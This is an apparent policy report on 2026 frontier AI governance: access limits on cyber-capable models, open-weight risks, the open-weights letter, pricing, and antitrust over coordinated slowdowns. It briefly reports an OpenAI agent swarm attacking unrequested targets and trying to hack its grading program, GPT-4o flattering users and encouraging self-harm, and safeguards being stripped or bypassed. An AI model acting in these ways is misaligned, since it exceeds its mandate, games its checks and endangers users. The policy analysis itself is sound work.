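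A less political explanation is that the two cases differed. Fable 5 was already public and someone had reported a way around its safeguards, whereas GPT-5.6 had not come out and OpenAI had been showing it to officials for weeks. An even-handed regulator might also have treated them differently. Anthropic was back on the market within three weeks, which would be lenient if the purpose was punishment. With only two cases and no published reasons, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and neither could a rejected customer or developer.

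Even a fair official would have this problem, because companies respond to the power itself as well as to its use. Airlines had reason to stay on good terms with the Board because it awarded routes. An AI company has a similar reason if Lutnick could change its customer list at any time, and a stronger reason if it needs investors' confidence before a share sale. Bove suggests this risk helped make Anthropic more willing to cooperate. Some of that cooperation improved safety testing, but the same pressure could be just as effective for a demand unrelated to safety.

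### Time for defenders to fix flaws

The best reply to all of these objections is that defenders need time. If a model can find thousands of unknown flaws in a few weeks, releasing it to everyone at once starts a race between people fixing the flaws and people exploiting them. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, but defenders have to confirm each flaw, write a fix, test it and get users to install it. Anthropic reported in June that these steps had become the bottleneck.

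A short list of approved users can protect many people. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and then fixed them, which benefited everyone who updated the browser, including people with no access to Mythos. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect over 100 million people. Choosing partners by the reach of their software inevitably favours large organisations, but it also protects more people, which is a good reason for it that is unrelated to shielding those organisations from competition.

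Restricting access to a model delays attackers only until they can get something similar. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. OpenAI nearly matched Mythos within about a month, but kept safeguards on the public version. The delay was therefore probably longer than a month, though nobody can say by how much, and it gets shorter whenever someone finds a way around the safeguards.

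The argument supports Anthropic's April list much better than the government's order of 12 June, which took the models away from defenders as well. Former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that the order had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research. The list of 26 June undid some of the damage but still left out foreign organisations whose software Americans use. The 13-day limit on GPT-5.6 gave 20 organisations little time to fix anything and mainly let the government finish testing.

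A short list cannot reach everyone who has something to defend. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and in June about 200 had them. Updates to widely used software such as Firefox do not protect the software that a bank or hospital has had written only for its own use. The longer such a list lasts, the more of the organisations left off it have to buy protection from a vendor on it.

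## Limits on open-weight models

A security firm that isn't on a list of approved users can still download an open-weight model, run it on rented chips and use it however it likes. Open-weight models are the cheapest rivals to the services that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell, so critics treat them as the test case for the claim of regulatory capture. An incumbent that wanted less of this competition could get it without a ban, through a rule requiring every developer to know who its users are or be able to withdraw a model. Such a rule would exclude open-weight developers, because a developer can do neither once strangers have copied the model.

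An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, would probably have ended open releases of the models it covered if enacted, because it required developers to be able to shut down a covered model completely. Open-weight developers objected that they could not shut down other people's copies. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, then narrowed the requirement to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill.

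### Duties that depend on keeping the weights private

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) identify which of the usual safety measures still work once a model's weights are public. They are from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. An open-weight developer has as much control over its model as a closed-model developer until release, after which it loses the measures that rely on running the model on its own computers.

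| Duty | Can an open-weight developer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and test results | Yes |
| Keep dangerous material out of the training data | Yes, and the effect partly survives later changes to the model |
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Yes, but it has to test versions that others might make |
| Release in stages | Yes, until it publishes the weights |
| Check users' identities | Only on its own service |
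| Monitor use and block abuse | Only on its own service |
| Label AI-generated output | Users can remove the label |
| Fix a flaw | It can publish a fix, but users need not install it |
| Report incidents | Only those it hears about |
| Withdraw the model | No |

The California and New York laws mostly require frameworks, risk assessments and reports, which an open-weight developer can produce. Amodei's proposed wait before a new model may help build the next one would be harder for such a developer to follow. It would also have to delay publishing the weights, because anyone who had them could use the model for that research during the wait.

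Staged release can replace some of the control that developers lose by publishing weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. An open-weight developer can therefore start by releasing a model only to approved partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, as long as it treats the restriction as temporary.

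Tse and colleagues also recommend stricter danger thresholds for open models. A closed model's filters and account checks absorb some of the risk, so they would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability. Z.AI has an obvious interest in lenient rules for open weights, and its support for this is fairly good evidence that closed-model companies did not invent the reason for stricter treatment. (Z.AI may also prefer writing its own rules to having a government write them.)

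### The safety case

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models to explain why being able to recall a model matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with downloaded copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has had more than three million downloads a month.

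Users can also remove an open model's safeguards by switching off the filters that run alongside it or by undoing its refusals with a modest amount of further training. Retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to do it. But one such group can publish its altered version for others to use, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

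The most durable defence so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because users can't reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, this filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. But filtering appeared ineffective when researchers tried it on gpt-oss, and a user can still supply the missing information in a document. Filtering also suits biology better than cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

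These reasons for caution apply to dangerous models, and most open models are not dangerous. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't matter much if the model is no help in making a weapon. Closed models aren't secure either, since Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Tse and colleagues set a red line for loss of control, but they leave it off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk.

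### How much a release adds to existing risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open releases by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what search engines, textbooks and other models already make possible. They found that most of the research at the time was too weak to show how large that added risk was.

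Estimates of how much an open-weight release helps attackers depend heavily on what it is compared with. A closed model may have the same ability as an open one but refuse to use it for an attack, and its developer may close the attacker's account. In that case, the open release adds nothing to the closed model's raw abilities, but it may add a lot to what an attacker can actually get the closed model to do.

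Small increases in risk can also build up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. If a regulator allows any release that raises the risk of a serious attack by no more than 5 percent over what is already possible, ten releases could each pass and together raise the risk to about 1.63 times its original level (1.05<sup>10</sup>).

OpenAI measured the marginal risk of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as good as possible at biological and hacking tasks, then compared it with other open and closed models. This altered version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 but was possibly a little better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI considered the added risk small enough to release the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives this result more weight,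 treating it as a sign that the release could add new biological capabilities. OpenAI was judging its own product, though it published its method.

By late 2026, the question was harder to dismiss in cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to create working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. More capable closed models existed by then, but Anthropic and OpenAI put safeguards on the public versions. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 privately avoids those safeguards, so its release probably did add to what attackers could do. How much it added would depend on how often they could already get past the safeguards on closed models, which the Firefox experiment doesn't measure.

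The limited evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports different answers for different models and kinds of harm. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues still complained that most evaluations did not systematically compare open models with existing alternatives. They recommend the most intensive checks for an open release that is more capable than the best closed models, standard checks for one that matches them, and light checks for one well behind. This is sensible for safety, but it would also give the toughest review to the open model that most threatens the incumbents' business.

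### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Kimi K3 performed almost as well as the best American models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, news reports about four days after the announcement said the Trump administration was reviving an effort to ban Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which he called theft.

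On 22 July 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics including Sacks said the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios noted that the government had no detailed safety standards for American models.

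On 24 July 2026 Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories argue that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training it themselves, and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. They ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as a common technique, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

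The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't see. They compare open weights with open-source software, which has often become safer because many people could inspect it. The comparison is only partly valid, because a programmer can read source code and correct the faulty line, but nobody can yet find most of a model's faults by reading its weights. Even if a safer version is released, attackers can keep using the unsafe one.

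OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), although both sell mostly closed models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a copy of the letter with the later signatures, listed more than 270 organisations by 3 August, but not Anthropic. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the leading companies' support was genuine. OpenAI gave up very little by signing, since a company can praise open weights in general and still ask for tests that a powerful open model would struggle to pass.

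In a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He added that the ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", and said that this had never been his goal.

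He asked instead for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States, whether or not it publishes the weights. He also disputed the signatories' view that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while even the best defence would take years.

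Mike Masnick (2026), founder of the technology blog Techdirt, thought Amodei was opposing a ban while asking for measures that would make good open models impossible. He argued that if tests catch dangerous abilities regardless of how a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also warned that compulsory testing could become an expensive formality that only the largest companies can manage.

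Masnick's argument about distillation overlooks Amodei's stated reason for a crackdown, which is mainly to slow down China. A safety test would not do that. Someone who doesn't share his fear of China has much less reason to accept the crackdown. Even if Amodei's purpose is sincere, the crackdown would make it harder for some of Anthropic's cheapest rivals to compete.

How badly it would handicap them is uncertain. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract some 16 million exchanges from its models. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for Kimi K3. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, an economist at Italy's central bank, gives a reason to doubt that copying is enough. If an imitator has a probability ε of departing from the original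 model's behaviour at each step, the probability of at least one departure in T steps is:

1 − (1 − ε)<sup>T</sup>

If a model has a 1 percent chance of going off course at each step, it will do so at least once in 63 percent of 100-step tasks, and a model trained only to imitate another has not learned how to recover. Moonshot could train that skill separately, so the calculation shows only that distillation is not enough by itself.

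Amodei's third measure, compulsory testing, applies the same rule to open and closed models but could easily produce different results. A tester who counts a closed model's filters as part of the product may pass it, then fail an open model with identical abilities because users can remove its filters. The safety argument supports that difference. The difference also makes the choice of what to test more important to open-weight developers than the price of the test, which Masnick emphasized most.

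Amodei's opposition to the ban is still some evidence against the capture charge, since a ban would have protected Anthropic more than anything else proposed in July. The Next Web found Anthropic's refusal to sign inconsistent, because the company had argued in June, when the government restricted Fable 5, that similar abilities were available elsewhere. But Amodei used nearly the same argument against a ban. He disagreed with the signatories about testing and about who benefits from wide access.

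### Prices and capability in late 2026

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. That gap was 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Anyone using a closed model's head start to fix software therefore has about half a year before a similar model may be available without working safeguards.

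Open-weight models are usually much cheaper than closed ones, but the gap is smaller for the newest models. By Taboga's figures, running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with the open model Kimi K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. Z.AI's weaker open model GLM-5.2 cost $712, but xAI's closed Grok 4.5 cost only $640. Kimi K3 was also the slowest of the six models compared. NeuronFeed reports that it needs at least eight machines with eight processors each, so few customers could run it themselves and most would have to pay a company to host it.

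American and European companies publish strong open models too. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.

A weaker model can take a lot of business from a stronger one. Suppose an open model costs a tenth as much per attempt as a closed one and completes 65 percent of a customer's tasks. The customer could try the open model first and send only the 35 percent it fails to the closed model. The average cost would be 0.10 + 0.35 × 1.00, or 45 percent of the cost of using the closed model for everything. This assumes that the customer can recognise failures at little expense, which is easier with code than with legal advice.

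### Who uses open models

Estimates of open models' market share vary widely because they count different customers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, commissioned a survey of 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that open models' share had risen from 11 to 19 percent in a year. Open models cost an average of about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed ones.

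At those prices, 19 percent of the tokens comes to only about 4 percent of the money:

(0.19 × 0.13) / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 0.04

That matches the spending share in 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). Chinese models received 89 percent of the small amount American businesses spend on open models, so a ban aimed only at China would have removed most of that spending.

Other counts put open models' share higher. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) cites figures from the data company Databricks in which open models' share of business traffic rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch models, the share of tokens going to the four leading American companies' closed models fell from 64 percent in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026. But Taboga notes that those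 companies' traffic on the site grew almost fortyfold because the whole market grew so fast.

Some customers have saved a great deal by switching to open-weight models. Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees, had been paying more for AI each month than for its staff. It said its costs fell by about 95 percent after it moved from Claude to DeepSeek's V4. Others were only experimenting. A PwC executive said in August that clients were very interested in open models but that PwC did not yet see them in use at scale (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*).

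In mid-2025, according to MIT Sloan, closed models handled nearly 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, even though open models reached about 90 percent of their performance and cost 87 percent less. Taboga attributes this to what comes with closed models, such as tools, reliable service and a company that a bank can hold liable. A limit on open weights would therefore protect closed-model companies from competitors that many of their customers have so far chosen not to use.

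### How open releases affect closed prices

Open models can lower prices even for people who never use them. In a simple bargaining model, the most that a closed provider can charge is the open price plus whatever the customer would pay for better quality and for avoiding the trouble of switching:

p<sub>closed</sub> ≤ p<sub>open</sub> + quality advantage + switching cost

An open model limits what closed providers can charge. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this effect in China, where industry reports held that DeepSeek had anchored prices since early 2025, including for customers who stayed with other providers. If the open model disappears, the limit depends on the next-best closed competitor.

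*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), the best available study of prices over time, combines current prices for 318 models with 62 price records since 2020. Prices began to fall faster around May 2024, when DeepSeek released its cheap open-weight V2. Among models costing less than $0.50 per million input tokens, prices halved about every 1.1 years. Market concentration fell by more than half between early 2023 and early 2026.

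Du's data can't separate DeepSeek's effect from other causes. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the same month at a sixth of GPT-4's original price, so closed companies were already undercutting competitors and their own older models. Du also found no steady price decline among flagship models, but defined a flagship as any model costing more than $5. Models that fell below that price dropped out of the group, which would hide some of the decline. The evidence fits the view that open releases push prices down, and it is strongest for cheap models. Nobody has a good estimate of how much prices would rise without open releases.

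The direct gain to incumbents from removing open models is easier to bound. On Menlo's figures, if every open token moved to a closed model at $0.70, closed providers' sales to businesses would rise from 81 to 100 percent of tokens, an increase of about 23 percent. Many customers would buy less at five times the price they pay now, so the actual gain would be smaller, though any general price increase would add to it. The gain is large enough to make the critics' suspicion reasonable.

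### Commercial interests on the open side

The signatories of the July letter also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and a market with many hosting companies gives it more customers than one with three or four large ones. Cheaper models led people to use more AI, although investors had feared they would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. The company's shares fell 17 percent in a few days in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 seemed to show that good AI needed fewer chips. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue then grew from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

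Microsoft and Dell sell the cloud services and servers that customers use to run downloaded models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that, without open models, would have to build on a competitor's service. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its own model on a Chinese open one. These companies would suffer little of the harm if someone misused an open model, just as Anthropic would bear little of the cost if businesses paid more for AI.

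A few signatories acted against an obvious short-term interest. Mistral, Arcee AI and Reflection develop open models outside China and could have expected to gain customers from a US ban on Chinese ones, yet all three were among the first 25 to sign the letter. They may have feared that a ban would later extend to them. Amazon's interests are the hardest to determine, because it signed in the letter's first ten days and released Ergo in December but also owns part of Anthropic.

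## Agreements among leading companies to set standards or slow down

Rival companies could also agree among themselves to hold back. Competition law usually weighs against such agreements, because customers depend on rivals trying to outdo each other. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported slowing down, and subscribers sued the companies within a week.

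### Why rivals might slow down together

Members of an ordinary cartel agree to produce less, so the price rises and they all earn more. An agreement to improve products more slowly has much the same effect. Each company spends less on research without losing customers, because its rivals are spending less too. Customers get a worse product than they would have under competition.

Take two invented AI companies, A and B. Racing costs a company $20 billion a year in research, and going slowly costs $8 billion. If both race, they split $60 billion in sales. If both slow down, customers spend slightly less, $56 billion, and the companies split that. If only one races, it sells $45 billion and leaves the other with $12 billion. Subtracting research costs gives each company's profit:

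| Yearly profit, $ billion | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|
| A races | A 10, B 10 | A 25, B 4 |
| A slows | A 4, B 25 | A 20, B 20 |

A earns more by racing whatever B does. If B races, A gets $10 billion by racing and $4 billion by slowing. If B slows, A gets $25 billion by racing and $20 billion by slowing. B faces the same choice, so both race and earn $10 billion each, although they would earn $20 billion each if they could rely on each other to slow down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

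The table leaves out everyone else. Suppose slower progress costs customers $30 billion a year in benefits they would have got from better products. Suppose also that an AI accident would do $5 trillion of damage to people outside the two companies. Those people and the customers together gain from a joint slowdown if:

Δp × D > L

Here Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of an accident, D is the damage from one, and L is what customers lose. If the slowdown cuts the chance from 2 percent to 1 percent, it saves an expected $50 billion, and outsiders are $20 billion better off. If the slowdown cuts the chance only to 1.9 percent, it saves an expected $5 billion, and outsiders are $25 billion worse off. Outsiders break even at a cut of 0.6 percentage points.

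Each company gains $10 billion in both cases, so the public can't judge a slowdown by whether the companies would profit from it. Whether the public should want one depends on Δp, and informed people disagree about the danger from AI by much more than 0.6 of a percentage point.

Legal liability could also resolve the dilemma. Suppose each company's racing adds $25 billion a year to the expected damage, and courts would make the company pay for it. If A raced, it would then lose $15 billion if B also raced and break even if B slowed down, so A would slow down without any agreement. But no company could pay $5 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit is much smaller than this calculation implies.

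The companies could also sustain a slowdown without a contract if each could see what the other was doing. Cheating earns A an extra $5 billion in the first year, but if B then goes back to racing, A earns $10 billion less in every later year. Cheating becomes attractive if A can hide it for long enough, or if a one-year lead is permanent, as it might be when a better model helps build the next one. Stigler argued in a 1964 article on oligopoly that cartels depend on catching members who cheat. An inspector who confirms that every company is going slowly therefore helps a cartel as well as a sincere safety agreement.

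A slowdown, like Altman and Brockman's ceiling on capability, leaves newcomers free to catch up, and the leaders' higher profits would attract more of them. The leaders would therefore gain most by both slowing down and controlling entry. Stigler expected an industry to prefer control over entry to a subsidy for the same reason. So a pacing agreement deserves more suspicion if the companies that made it also write the standards newcomers must meet.

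### Amodei's proposal of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

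Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, with similar faults, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that some security experts called this far-fetched. Amodei's essay also argues that extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, when others proposed a pause. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could have learned little from them. With the current models, an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. In the formula's terms, Amodei thinks Δp was close to zero in 2023 and is now large, though the essay doesn't give a number.

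The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded outside evaluators, as in Amodei's November plan. These evaluators, who might come from the research organisation METR, would check safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified. Companies would keep training models throughout.

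Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This would move them from the top left of the table to the bottom right, which is also what a cartel would offer its members. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but this was a fairly easy promise to keep, since evaluators alone don't slow a company much. Its later decision to delay training its next model is better evidence of sincerity, because a cartel member has no reason to cut its output alone.

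The second step could break the law, as Amodei acknowledged. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the essay's request that the American government mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them. To do that, Amodei wrote, the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not believe it needed to "wait for an antitrust exemption" or a new law before beginning. The two may have been discussing different kinds of cooperation, since companies can compare safety tests without much legal risk, but agreeing on how fast to improve their products is riskier.

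### What competitors may already discuss

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

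Under these rules, AI companies can already warn each other about a hacker or a security flaw, compare methods for testing whether a model would help make a weapon, and pay for joint research. They can also write technical standards, particularly if other companies may take part and adopting the standard is voluntary. A 1984 law, which Congress later extended to standards bodies, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government face only ordinary damages, instead of triple damages, if they lose a case. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller concludes that frontier companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

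Competitors start to face legal risk when they discuss what they will build and when. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) took this position in advice to the antitrust agencies. It asked them to explicitly protect shared evaluations and the exchange of information about AI misuse, but to keep treating exchanges about future prices, output and "innovation plans" as highly suspect. A pacing agreement is an exchange about innovation plans. The firm invests in start-ups that compete with the leading companies, so the position serves its interests, but it is also close to existing law.

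Two antitrust cases show why a good cause might not make such an agreement legal. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. That slowdown hurt people outside the industry, who breathed the exhaust. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept the danger of competition as a defence. Companies that agreed to slow AI down because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

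The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could make the rules clearer without Congress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that they are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000. An article in Lawfare proposes that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants them to restore the old safe harbour for companies with a combined market share of up to 20 percent. That would help a group of start-ups but probably not OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which together sell much more than 20 percent of the AI that businesses buy.

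### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Huamani, they allege that the companies reached most of their agreement to slow down on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort.

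The subscribers claim that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, which is the loss L in the formula. They object to a private agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if self-serving agreements between powerful companies control safety.

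The plaintiffs' hardest task will be to prove an agreement. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, they need facts that suggest a real agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. The executives did more than behave alike, since they replied to each other in public. But as far as outsiders know, they didn't agree on how much to slow down, for how long, or how to detect cheating. Amodei had also written that this kind of coordination would need the government's help, which weakens the claim that the companies completed a deal that day.

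The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI unveiled a large set of new products on 29 September, eleven days after the suit. With so many new products, any slowdown would have been hard for subscribers to notice.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a ruling. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect triple damages and these companies have many subscribers. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint safety work that clearly helps the public.

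### The Banks and Schiff bill

On 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would remove most of this risk. In his office's *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Banks presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage. Senator Schiff's office (2026) argued in a one-page summary, which has the same title as the bill, that the law already lets companies share information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for threats to AI.

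The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies when they exchange information or assistance about an AI security risk, and when they agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce such a risk. Its definition of risk goes well beyond espionage. It includes theft by hostile countries, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement, and so covers nearly everything in Amodei's essay.

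The July bill protects the agreements themselves. An earlier, narrower version, which Representative Latta of Ohio offered as an amendment in June, would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate delays, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

Companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing before they started a joint delay, describing the risk and the proposed restriction. They would not need permission or have to wait for an answer. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. That is a demanding standard for companies that stand to earn billions from slowing down, although a court might accept the extra profit as a side effect rather than a purpose.

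Under the bill, the attorney general could stop an agreement only if the companies failed to prove their purpose or the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. No one would have to compare the safety gain with what customers lose. In the invented example, the bill would therefore protect the weak slowdown, which reduced the risk slightly but left outsiders $25 billion worse off.

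Mills reports that the sponsors say the bans on price-fixing stay intact. The clause that rules out price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts refers only to the exchange of information, not to the agreements to delay. An agreement on prices would still be illegal, since it isn't a limit on release or development, but it is less clear whether a boycott would be. Three leading companies might agree to deny a start-up the use of their models because they considered it careless, and describe this as limiting the use of AI for safety. If the start-up sued, the companies would have to prove that safety was their only substantial purpose.

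But the start-up might have trouble finding out about the agreement, because the Justice Department would have to keep the notice secret. Secrecy is easier to justify for a notice describing a flaw that attackers could exploit than for the fact that several companies have agreed to hold a product back for six months. Publishing a short version of each notice would let customers and competitors object, with little risk to security.

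The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026), and the House did the same with a matching bill (*H.R. 9914 (119th)*, 2026). Congress had passed neither by early December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

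### Whether the companies need an exemption

Usual allies of both parties opposed the antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse" and set out how to structure safety talks without an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition.

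AI companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration described their campaign as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This exemption is a bigger request than Amodei's waiver for conversations. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits themselves. Companies that want a slowdown and don't mind how they get it could consistently make both requests, but they would write the terms under an exemption, so Ferguson had some reason to ask which they would prefer.

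The best argument for the bill is that companies' lawyers are cautious and may discourage collaboration that is legal. If a lawyer tells engineers not to discuss a dangerous training method with a competitor, the engineers will probably keep quiet even if a court would have allowed the conversation. An article in Just Security argues that legal uncertainty deters useful collaboration, and that the bill follows a precedent Congress set for cybersecurity in 2015.

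In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel, so its views may not represent those of the profession. Still, the panel's answer fits the law fairly well. Guidance could reassure companies about sharing tests and warnings, which is most of what they say they want to do.

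Guidance couldn't protect companies that agreed to a real speed limit, because the agencies can't stop private plaintiffs from suing or tell courts how to rule. The companies would need either an antitrust exemption or a law that set the limit itself. A law would avoid the antitrust problem, since obeying a government limit isn't an agreement with competitors. The companies could also legally ask for such a law together, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that railways could campaign jointly for laws against truckers, even if they meant to destroy the truckers as competitors. By his November plan, Amodei had moved to this approach and wanted Congress to act.

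### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

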